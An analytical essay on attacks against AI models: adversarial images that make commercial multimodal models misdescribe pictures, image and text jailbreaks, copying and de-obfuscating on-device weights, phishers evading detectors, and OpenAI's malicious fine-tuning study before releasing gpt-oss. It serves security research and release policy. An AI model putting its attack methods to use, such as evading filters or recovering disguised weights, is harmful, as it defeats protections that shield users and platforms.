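Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) needed only three CLIP encoders for the attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They noticed that when earlier attacks failed, commercial models often described the images in vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract". The perturbations had affected the descriptions but contained too little detail to suggest a particular object.

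Their method, M-Attack, adds the detail by working on one part of the photograph at a time. At every step, it crops the photograph at random, keeping at least half, and enlarges the crop to full size. It then moves the crop's embedding closer to that of the picture being imitated, which may also be cropped. After 300 steps, the crops have covered the photograph many times over. Without cropping, the two embeddings ended up closer together on the surrogates, but most attacks on commercial models failed, apparently because they exploited quirks of the surrogates that the commercial models did not share.

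Li and colleagues tested 100 pairs of pictures, with pixel changes of up to 16/255, and judged success in two ways. In the first, the target model described both the altered picture and the one it imitated, and a language model rated how similar the descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. In the second, people listed keywords for each imitated picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked how many of them matched the target model's description of the altered picture.

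| Target | Similar description | At least one keyword | At least half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

People usually quote the 95% on GPT-4o, but a description can pass that test while leaving out much of the imitated picture. GPT-4o's descriptions matched every keyword only 13% of the time. With a smaller perturbation budget of 8/255, the first measure fell to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude, and at 4/255 it fell to 26%, 11% and 1%. The attack was still far better than earlier ones, the best of which reached 42% on GPT-4o at the full budget.

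Models that reason before answering were no more resistant. M-Attack succeeded against OpenAI's o1 on 94% of pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text, after the encoder has misread the picture.

### Why Claude seemed safer

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also resisted M-Attack fairly well, with the attack succeeding 37% of the time. Much of this resistance came from the choice of surrogates. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes most of the same researchers, compared surrogate encoders that cut a picture into square patches of different sizes. An improved attack fooled Claude 3.7 on 16% of pictures when it used two encoders with 16-pixel patches, and on 70% when it used two with 32-pixel patches. Against GPT-4o, the attack worked better with the smaller patches, succeeding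 on 96% of pictures compared with 79% for the larger ones.

A hidden architecture can therefore protect a model while attackers are using the wrong surrogates. It did not protect Claude 3.7 for long, since Zhao and colleagues found a good pair of encoders after trying four. Their search used the model's answers, so the 70% figure slightly overstates what a transfer attack alone would achieve.

### M-Attack-V2 and the models of 2026

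The improved attack, M-Attack-V2, fixes a weakness in the cropping. Two crops that share most of their area can have nearly perpendicular gradients. The surrogates cut a picture along a fixed grid, so a small shift puts different pixels into every patch. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one crop's gradient and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the crops' errors, the variance of an average over $K$ crops is at most

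$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.05, for example, this is about 0.15$\sigma^2$. A hundred crops would lower it to 0.06$\sigma^2$ but take ten times the computation. The attack also targets two more pictures similar to the one it imitates, and uses four CLIP encoders with a mix of patch sizes.

The table shows success rates at 16/255, judged by the similarity of descriptions. The fourth column adds two non-CLIP surrogates: a small open multimodal model and an encoder trained without captions.

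| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, two more surrogates | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 83% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 99% | 88% |

The results in every column except the last are rough because they come from only 100 pairs. Zhao and colleagues report 76% for GPT-6 Luna in their main comparison but 58% in a test of different budgets, apparently with the same settings. The 1,000-pair results are more reliable and mostly lower.

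Since 2025, Claude has gone from the hardest target to one of the easiest, while OpenAI's models have gone from among the easiest to among the hardest. M-Attack fooled GPT-5 on 98% of pictures and GPT-6 Astra on 40%, though different language models judged the two results. OpenAI kept both models' weights secret, so secrecy cannot explain the difference. OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 to resist such attacks, or switched to an encoder that resembles CLIP less. The extra surrogates raised success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points, which gives some support to the second explanation.

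Smaller perturbations still make the attack much weaker. At 4/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on at most 20% of pictures against the GPT-6 models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but on 57% against Grok 4.7. People can also sometimes see the changes at 16/255. When they knew that some pictures had been altered, they picked out 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, while wrongly flagging only 2% and 7% of the unaltered ones, respectively.

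Cleaning a picture before the model processes it can help, but only if the model's owner does it aggressively. JPEG compression left the attack's success rate on GPT-4o at 97%. A mild setting of DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, lowered it to 72%, and a strong setting lowered it to 7%. The strong setting nearly redraws the picture, which could lose details that honest customers ask about. The attack also wasn't adapted to the cleaning.

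Other attacks reach similar success rates on other models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69% on Claude 4.6 and 77% on Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash with 1,000 pairs each. Its attack succeeded on 67% on average, 21.5 percentage points more than the strongest earlier attack. On GPT-5.6 Luna it raised the rate from 25% to 56%, so the older attacks had made that model look much safer than it was.

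The attacks work in the ordinary browser versions of commercial models as well as through developers' interfaces. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT, Gemini and Claude models misdescribing altered pictures in the browser, for example calling a panda a dog. The attacks also need little computing time. M-Attack took about 22 seconds per picture on one consumer graphics card, and a light version of M-Attack-V2 took 24.

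*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), whose attacks also got images past moderation, warns that such success rates apply only to the models and settings tested. A commercial service can change between two runs of the same experiment.

### Making a model break its rules

Misdescription threatens content filters, which fail when the model misreads an image. Many people worry more about jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give harmful help its developer trained it to refuse. The evidence that jailbreaks transfer is much weaker.

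Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, on more than 40 open multimodal models, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They computed images to make a model answer many kinds of harmful requests. Every image worked on the model used to compute it, but hardly ever on another model. It made no difference whether the two models shared an encoder or a language model. An image computed on eight models together worked on all eight, but was no more likely to work on others.

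The exceptions were close relatives of the attacked model. When two models started out identical and one received additional training data, an image made to attack one partly worked on the other. Harmfulness, as scored by Claude 3 Opus, rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the relatives, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of the same model gradually removed the effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight close relatives of a target together, the image worked almost as well as possible on the target. But even then, changing how the target's adapter was trained prevented transfer. An outsider is unlikely to have eight close relatives of a commercial model unless its owner publishes them.

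They failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, but stress that they do not claim such jailbreaks are impossible. They also suspect that an image gives the attacker too much freedom, because with so many possible images it is easy to find one that jailbreaks eight particular models and no others.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers an explanation based on the adapter. To the language model, a picture is not input in the way that text is. It arrives as numbers in the model's internal representation, and every adapter produces these numbers differently. The paper illustrates the consequence with two networks that compute the same function but whose internal representations are random rotations of each other. A perturbation of the input does the same harm to both. The best perturbation of the first network's internal representation does, on average, only a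 fraction

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of that harm to the second, where $H$ is the number of internal dimensions, and half the time it pushes the second network the other way. With 4,096 dimensions the fraction is about 1.2%.

The paper acknowledges that real networks differ by more than a rotation, but its experiments support the same conclusion. No two of the multimodal models it compared represented images similarly just after the adapter. Perturbations applied directly at that point, bypassing the encoder and adapter, did transfer between models. Text attacks also transferred, although their success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target model. Text may therefore work better than images for an attacker who wants a model to break its rules.

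This explanation seems to conflict with M-Attack's success, since M-Attack also alters a picture. The two attacks probably need different things from the adapter, which passes the encoder's interpretation of the picture to the language model. If the encoder represents the picture as a cake, any working adapter will pass that on, and the attacker doesn't need to know how. An attacker who wants to override the language model's training has to make the adapter output particular numbers, and those numbers differ from model to model.

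Later work has found some transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 32% on three small commercial models, compared with 20% for the same requests without an attack. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports a 17% success rate on GPT-4o at a budget of 32/255. M-Attack used half that budget to make the same model misdescribe 95% of pictures. The two rates measure different things, but the gap is too large for scoring alone to explain.

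### Why outsiders cannot compute the gap

For these models, outsiders can measure only the black-box half of the white-box/black-box gap.

Transfer attacks can still put an upper limit on how much secrecy protects a model, if we assume that a white-box attack would always succeed. At 16/255, a white-box attack could beat M-Attack-V2 with the larger set of surrogates by at most 1 percentage point on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Secrecy therefore barely protects these three models against misdescription at that budget. On GPT-6 Astra, the limit is 27 points at 16/255 and 87 points at 4/255. The 87-point limit is too loose to be informative, because the weights might let an attacker fool Astra on nearly every picture, or Astra might be robust enough that they would barely help.

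Open models allow a direct comparison of attacks with and without access to the target's weights, and for jailbreaks the gap in success rates can be very wide. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests, an older attack succeeded on 98% of requests against the model whose weights it used, but on an average of 20% against five others. Those five complied with 41% of the same requests when there was no attack, so the attack image made them more likely to refuse. Cui and colleagues' own attack closed most of the gap, succeeding on 82% of requests against the model it was computed on and 71% against the rest. The older attack's results are therefore a poor guide to how much secrecy would protect a commercial model now.

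The companies could settle whether keeping weights secret protects their models. Each could run a white-box attack and the best published transfer attack on its own model, using the same images, and publish both success rates without revealing any weights.

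## Models installed on the user's own device

The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini keep their weights on servers that outsiders can't reach. Many other models run on the customer's computer, phone or car, where they respond faster and can keep private data on the device. The model's owner may still want the weights to stay secret, but an attacker who has the device can inspect its memory and watch the model run. Only one attacker has to succeed, because customers usually all have the same model.

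### Chrome's phishing filter

Google's Chrome browser has a built-in filter against phishing, the use of fake web pages to steal passwords and other private data. Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), when Chrome had more than a billion users. A blocklist stopped known phishing addresses, and the filter was meant to catch new ones. It ran on the user's computer and gave every page a score between 0 and 1. Chrome displayed any page that scored below 0.5 and requested a further check from Google's servers for the rest.

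The filter was a logistic regression with 2,130 weights:

$$z = w_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} w_i \prod_j v_{ij}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^z}{1+e^z}$$

Each rule $i$ combines up to four features $v_{ij}$, such as a particular phrase in the text. If any feature is missing from the page, its value is zero and the rule has no effect.

Google had stored the features only as hashes, codes that can't be directly turned back into the original text, but the weights were readable in the computer's memory. Liang and colleagues copied the weights, then hashed large collections of words and web addresses and looked for matches with the stored hashes. In about a dozen hours they identified 815 of the 1,009 features, which gave them 85% of the rules in full.

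In a model this simple, the weights show which features lower the score, so the attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient. Liang and colleagues took 100 real phishing pages and either added features typical of honest pages or removed suspicious ones. Both methods got all 100 past the filter. One page, which imitated Chase Bank's login page, originally scored 0.9986. Adding six phrases that visitors couldn't see reduced its score to 0.2784. This lowered $z$ from about 6.6 to −1.0, or roughly 1.25 per phrase.

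The paper doesn't report a response from Google. The company later added a second classifier, a neural network that takes a small screenshot of the page as input. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested the new system in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* and found that the 2016 technique still fooled the old classifier. They also copied the new network, about 3 megabytes, from the browser's memory.

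Its format was a minor obstacle. To save space, the network stored each number as a whole number $Q$ from 0 to 255, and the software that ran it couldn't calculate gradients. Each $Q$ stands for a real number

$$R = (Q - Z)\,S$$

where the model file gives $Z$ and $S$. With $Z = 128$ and $S = 0.007874$, for example, a stored 255 stands for 1.0. Miao and colleagues used this rule to rebuild the network in ordinary software that does calculate gradients. They then altered 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier had caught, and all 135 got through with changes that most users would hardly notice. Two simple defences caught most of the altered pages again, so Google could have made the filter considerably stronger without hiding it any better.

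These success rates don't show how much having the weights helped, because Liang and colleagues didn't measure how well an attacker would do without them. Trial and error might also have worked, because anyone can open a test page in Chrome and see whether a warning appears. However, Chrome sends the addresses of high-scoring pages to Google.

### Tesla's driver assistance and Cylance's antivirus

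In March 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that it had taken full control of the driver-assistance computer in a Tesla Model S. This let the researchers study how the car's vision system processed camera images. They switched on the wipers by showing the car an image on a screen, and made it steer towards the oncoming lane by placing three small stickers on the road. Tesla replied that it had already fixed the main software vulnerability in updates in 2017 and 2018, and that the stickers weren't a realistic concern because a driver can override the system at any time. Fixing the vulnerability makes it harder to gain access to the vision system, but doesn't make the system more resistant to deceptive images or stickers.

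A few months later, the security firm Skylight Cyber examined a Cylance antivirus product that ran a machine-learning model on the customer's computer. The researchers worked out how the product scored files and found that it strongly favoured a certain video game. When they added text from the game's files to malware, the product accepted most of the several hundred samples they tried. Cylance, by then owned by BlackBerry, denied that this was a universal bypass but acknowledged the problem and issued a fix.

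The Cylance case shows that an attacker may need to learn only a little about a model to evade it. Once the researchers knew about the game, they and anyone they told could disguise one malicious file after another without further analysis.

### Secure hardware and disguised weights

A device can hide a model's weights from its user if its processor has a trusted execution environment (such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone), a sealed area that even the operating system can't read. Running the whole model there would be safest, but these areas have too little memory and computing power for a modern language model. Developers therefore use the sealed area for the steps that need little computation, and an ordinary graphics processor for the large matrix multiplications, with the weights disguised.

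For an input $X$ and weights $W$, the graphics processor receives only a disguised version $\widetilde{W}$. It returns $X\widetilde{W}$, and the sealed area undoes the disguise to obtain $XW$. Undoing it has to be much cheaper than computing $XW$ directly, or there would be no point in splitting the work. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that this requirement has led developers to similar designs. The disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of

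$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

Here $S$ changes a small number of weights, $L$ adds a simple pattern to the whole matrix, $D$ rescales each column and $\Pi$ shuffles the columns.

The disguise fails because it leaves the direction of each column largely exposed. Companies often make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, or training it further on their own data, which changes the weights only a little. Suppose a column of the private model is (3, 4). The disguise doubles it to (6, 8) and moves it somewhere else in the matrix. If the public model has a column (3.1, 3.9), the attacker can compare the two and find that they point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9996. The match shows where the disguised column belongs and roughly how long it should be. Real columns have hundreds of entries, so accidental matches are unlikely.

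The pattern $L$ is harder to remove from a single disguised copy. But several schemes change the disguise regularly, which lets the attacker isolate $L$ by comparing versions of the same weights. Changing the disguise more often can therefore make the weights easier to recover, whereas changing a cryptographic key normally improves security.

Zhou and colleagues turned this into an attack called Collapse. The attacker knows the public model, records the disguised weights and has labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data. The attacker undoes as much of the disguise as possible, then fine-tunes the result on these examples. Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on four text or image classifiers with between 86 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

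The study divides the accuracy of the finished copy by the accuracy of a black-box copy. The attacker makes the black-box copy by fine-tuning the public model on the same examples, without using the disguised weights.

| What the attacker fine-tunes | Average accuracy | Relative to the black-box copy |
|---|---|---|
| Public model (the black-box copy) | 62.5% | 1.00 |
| Disguised weights, unprocessed | 40–41% | 0.63–0.66 |
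| Weights recovered with Collapse | 90.0–90.6% | 1.44–1.45 |
| True weights | 91.1% | 1.46 |

The recovered weights gave the attacker about 98% of the benefit of the true ones, measured by how well the copy does its job. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial examples computed on the copies also fool the originals. Such examples would probably work almost as well as a white-box attack, since Qaiss and colleagues found that even partial copies of a network made attacks on it more successful.

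The experiments covered the disguises from five published schemes (NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak) and the full formula. They left out two schemes that fit the formula, Soter and Magnitude, and two that use different disguises, GroupCover and ShadowNet. Every model tested had a public ancestor that the attacker could identify. A model that a company trained privately from scratch should be harder to recover this way, because the attacker would have nothing to match the columns against.

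Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, which mixes columns together so that their directions change. Collapse averaged 62.2% accuracy against it, no better than the black-box copy. But they didn't adapt the attack to this disguise, and they explicitly don't claim general security. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 had also held up until someone designed an attack for them.

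Splitting the work is also slow. A prototype took about 0.9 seconds to run one of the twelve layers of BERT, a small language model, with either the old or the new disguises. The graphics processor's calculations took only 5 or 6 milliseconds of that, and disguising the data, moving it and undoing the disguise took the rest. A commercial version would presumably be faster.

Graphics processors with their own sealed areas would make the disguises unnecessary. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips have them, but many consumer devices don't. Sealed areas can also leak. Zhou and colleagues assume that their sealed area is secure, but they cite research in which attackers recovered weights by causing memory errors or watching data that passes between chips.

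Even if secure hardware hid the weights perfectly, attackers would still have black-box access to the model. On their own device, they can usually query it as often as they like, without paying per query or being monitored for suspicious patterns. Secure hardware would add almost no protection for undefended image classifiers, since query attacks already succeed against them nearly as often as white-box attacks. Nor would it make PubDef safe to install on users' devices, because that defence is also vulnerable to query attacks.

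### How real phishers get past detectors

The attackers described so far have all been researchers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals do anything similar. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning phishing detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone.

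The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Two researchers tried to work out which tricks the phishers had used in a set of 100 evasive pages. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the counts for each trick, which add up to more than 100 because some pages used several.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
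| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

None of these tricks requires weights, a surrogate or queries. A phisher only has to guess that the detector looks for familiar names and logos. But the researchers inferred the tricks from the finished pages, so they couldn't tell how many phishers knew something about the model. A phisher may have blurred a logo for some other reason or by accident.

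The way the company collected the pages may also have hidden more sophisticated attacks. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe a similar commercial detector, which measures how closely a page resembles the pages of known brands. It treats a page as phishing if it is very confident that the page is an imitation, and as harmless if its confidence is low. Human analysts look at the cases in between, and the 9,000 uncertain pages came from this kind of middle group. A phisher who had used the weights well would have aimed for low confidence, so the analysts would probably never have seen the page. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

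### Whether secrecy kept the phishers from using gradients

Phishers may have used crude tricks instead of gradient attacks because the detector's weights were secret, which would show that secrecy works. Chrome's filter gives some reason to doubt this, because anyone with the right skills has been able to recover its weights since at least 2016. If secrecy were the main obstacle, criminals should have used those weights in attacks, but nobody seems to have documented a case. This is only weak evidence, since a well-made attack might go unnoticed there too.

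A simpler explanation is that phishers choose the easiest method that works. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so an attacker in a hurry might well have preferred the method that needed more queries.

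*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Outsiders usually can't query these systems, let alone see their gradients, so the paper considers simple blind changes the most practical attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers who can make queries could run much the same search as a gradient attack but pick the changes at random.

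However, a phishing page has to fool people as well as the detector, and crude tricks can make it less convincing. In an experiment with 470 participants, Yuan and colleagues found that people recognised real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Draganovic and colleagues judged most of the evasive pages they received poorly made, though the best ones deceived almost all of their 126 participants. When Miao and colleagues used Chrome's weights to modify pages, the pages looked nearly the same as before. Weights could therefore become more valuable to phishers if detectors started catching blurry logos and missing names.

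For now, the phishing evidence suggests that keeping weights secret is mostly irrelevant, because the attacks that succeed don't need the weights. Defences that depend on secrecy may still be useful. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. But when a model is installed on a user's device, the model's owner can't count on the attacker's knowledge staying limited.

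## Publishing weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss and the release decision

A developer can also choose to let anyone download a model's weights. OpenAI did this on 5 August 2025 with two text-only language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one has about 117 billion weights but fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Its licence lets people modify the model and build products on it.

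OpenAI's main safety study before the release looked at what somebody could turn gpt-oss into, which has little to do with adversarial examples. The company didn't reason that publishing weights is harmless if attackers can fool a model almost as easily without them.

### The worst-case study

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. An attacker who has the weights can keep training the model until it stops refusing harmful requests or gets better at a harmful task, which the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. Developers had usually judged the risk of an open release by how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version.

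The researchers imagined an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a million dollars or more on computing, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They acted as this attacker in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own training methods.

The relevant threshold was "High" capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 below High in both fields, so a retrained gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below it too. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) to see how much the release would add to what anyone could already download.

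For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, to search the web and to answer specialist questions. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It became very good at written questions but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point, and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1.

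The biology comparison used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker could get from the closed model after bypassing its safeguards. The comparison therefore didn't count any protection that o3's refusals provide.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The training barely helped, raising the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error and leaving it below o3's. In simulated networks that require a long chain of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up too soon, and had little to do with security. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters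 of the professional ones. That might be feasible on an attacker's own computers, but so many attempts on somebody else's system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach High in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained gpt-oss without any retraining. OpenAI released the weights. It had also shown the method to three outside reviewers, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

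### How far the result reaches

Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other open models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. The true lead of gpt-oss over them was therefore probably smaller than the measured one, which strengthens the case for releasing it. Other limits of the study weaken that case. The training data were fairly small and the supporting software was simple, so a determined attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than the researchers did.

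Retraining can also improve a model's cybersecurity skills far more than it did for gpt-oss. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai made its 2026 model GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning the previous version, GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. The new model was so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that Z.ai delayed publishing its weights to test its safety first. Few attackers, however, have Z.ai's skills or computers.

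A more basic weakness of the comparison with other open models is that its result depends on what competitors have already published. The comparison measures marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records a high-level consensus that this is the right measure. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out during the study, and OpenAI concluded, partly because of them, that gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

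If every developer reasons like this, each release makes the next one look safer. Suppose ten companies publish models in turn, each scoring 3 points higher on a dangerous skill than the best open model before it. Each adds little, but together they raise the best open model's score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### Altered inputs and altered models

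In malicious fine-tuning, the attacker modifies a copy of the model and runs it privately. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, and the attacker sends an adversarial example, which is an altered input, to a model that somebody else runs.

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on gpt-oss. An attacker who wants another customer's details has to find an input that makes the assistant reveal them, and can test inputs on an exact copy of the underlying model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't need the bank's assistant or an adversarial input, because they can download gpt-oss and retrain it to stop refusing.

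The study tested only attacks that modify the model. OpenAI separately tested gpt-oss against known jailbreaks, which gpt-oss resisted about as well as the closed o4-mini. On requests about non-violent crime, for example, both models gave safe answers about 98% of the time. But these tests used ready-made prompts rather than inputs computed from the weights, so they don't show how much access to the weights would help an attacker.

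The white-box/black-box gap, by contrast, concerns only evasion. Publishing the weights would let through about three more of every 1,000 altered pictures for an undefended picture filter with a gap of 0.3 points, and about 280 more for an adversarially trained one with a gap of 28 points. The gap measures successes per attempt, but publication may also increase the number of attempts by making each one easier. It also lets the attacker prepare the picture offline, so an owner watching for suspicious queries sees none until the finished picture arrives.

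Even if the gap is small, people with their own copy of the weights can retrain the model, use it where the developer can't see them, and keep it forever. OpenAI acknowledged before the release that it wouldn't be able to add protections later or revoke anyone's access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, warns that developers can't recall them and that users can get around the built-in safeguards.

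*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that a single retrained copy can spread to many users who couldn't have made it themselves. Some harm may be accidental, because fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safety training. The paper also notes that the largest open models take so much computing power to run and retrain that the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

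A release decision has to start with what the model does and who would want to misuse it, because a large gap doesn't show that publishing is dangerous. A robust classifier of garden birds might have a gap of 28 points, but hardly anyone would gain from fooling or retraining it.

### A driving-perception network

A driving-perception network finds lanes, signs and pedestrians in a car's camera images. A criminal would gain little by retraining a private copy, so evasion is the main concern. Someone with the weights could design a sticker or sign that misleads every car using the same network.

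It is uncertain how much the weights would help an attacker, because the gaps measured so far come from small digital changes to photographs. A sticker has to work from different distances and in different light, but its designer can make it as conspicuous as a real advertisement. The manufacturer should therefore measure the gap with physical objects. If the gap is small, the network's vulnerability to attack is a bigger concern than whether its weights are secret.

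Publishing could also harm other manufacturers, because the published network would probably be a good surrogate for attacking their networks. The company that gets credit for openness would therefore not bear all of the risk.

But publishing the weights would also let independent researchers search directly for dangerous failures and check the manufacturer's safety claims. The researchers who copied Chrome's phishing network also found two simple defences for it, so outside scrutiny can produce fixes as well as criticism. A manufacturer could get some of this benefit by lending the weights to a few laboratories, although testers it chooses are less independent.

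The network would be easier to patch than most published models, because the manufacturer can still send updates to its cars. But attackers would still find the old weights useful as a surrogate, so an update would help most if it made the network more robust. Lending the weights to testers seems better than publishing them if the network has a large gap, but the case for publishing is much stronger if the gap is small.

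### A safety classifier

A safety classifier flags messages or chatbot answers that are harmful. OpenAI has published one called gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks text against a policy that its operator writes.

Evasion matters even more here, because people always have a motive to get forbidden text past the filter. With the weights, they can test thousands of wordings on their own computers without risking their accounts, and if a platform runs the published weights unchanged, their copy is identical to its filter. Retraining that copy wouldn't help them directly, since the platform runs its own.

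A platform can keep its written policy secret even if the weights are public. A secret policy is closer to a proper key than secret weights are, because the platform can replace a leaked policy in minutes. But it is a weak key, because platforms forbid much the same things and tell their users most of the rules, so an attacker can write a plausible policy and test attacks against it. Fine-tuning the classifier privately might help more, as it did against Schaeffer and colleagues' image jailbreaks, but it may not weaken attacks on text classifiers in the same way.

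A published classifier may also help people attack closed classifiers that do a similar job. But publication lets outsiders check whether the classifier wrongly flags certain dialects or misses threats in less common languages. It also gives small platforms a filter they couldn't have built, which they can run without sending private messages to another company.

A published model is harder to patch than a car. As Tse and colleagues note, a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and a flaw in a popular open model can affect many products at once. Publishing a safety classifier therefore seems reasonable if the platforms using it have other protections, such as limits on new accounts and human review. A published classifier would be a poor choice as the only barrier to something dangerous.

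### A general language model

For a capable language model, the risk of modification can outweigh every other consideration in deciding whether to release the weights. A model that can help a company fix its software may also help a criminal break into it, and a criminal who has the weights can remove the developer's restrictions.

Developers have looked for safeguards that survive retraining, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such cut. The cut therefore gave OpenAI little extra protection, though more thorough filtering might work better.

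An open language model can also help people attack closed ones. OpenAI made CLIP, the usual surrogate for image attacks on GPT-4o. gpt-oss can't be a surrogate for image attacks because it reads only text, but text attacks developed on it might transfer. OpenAI trained it with methods similar to those used for o3, so it could be a better surrogate than most for OpenAI's closed models. Wallace and colleagues didn't measure whether attacks transfer from gpt-oss to those models.

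Outside testing is especially valuable for the gpt-oss models. Researchers often need a model's weights to study how it works internally. OpenAI also avoided training gpt-oss to make its written reasoning look acceptable, so that researchers could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Whoever runs a copy of the model, rather than OpenAI, now has to patch it. A business can train its copy to resist a new jailbreak without waiting for OpenAI, but another business may never hear of the problem.

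OpenAI decided whether to publish weights based on a model's capability. It published the gpt-oss weights after finding the model below High. At the time, it was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and offering it only as a hosted service. This rule is sensible as long as the tests are good, but it doesn't account for the gap.

### The 2026 debate

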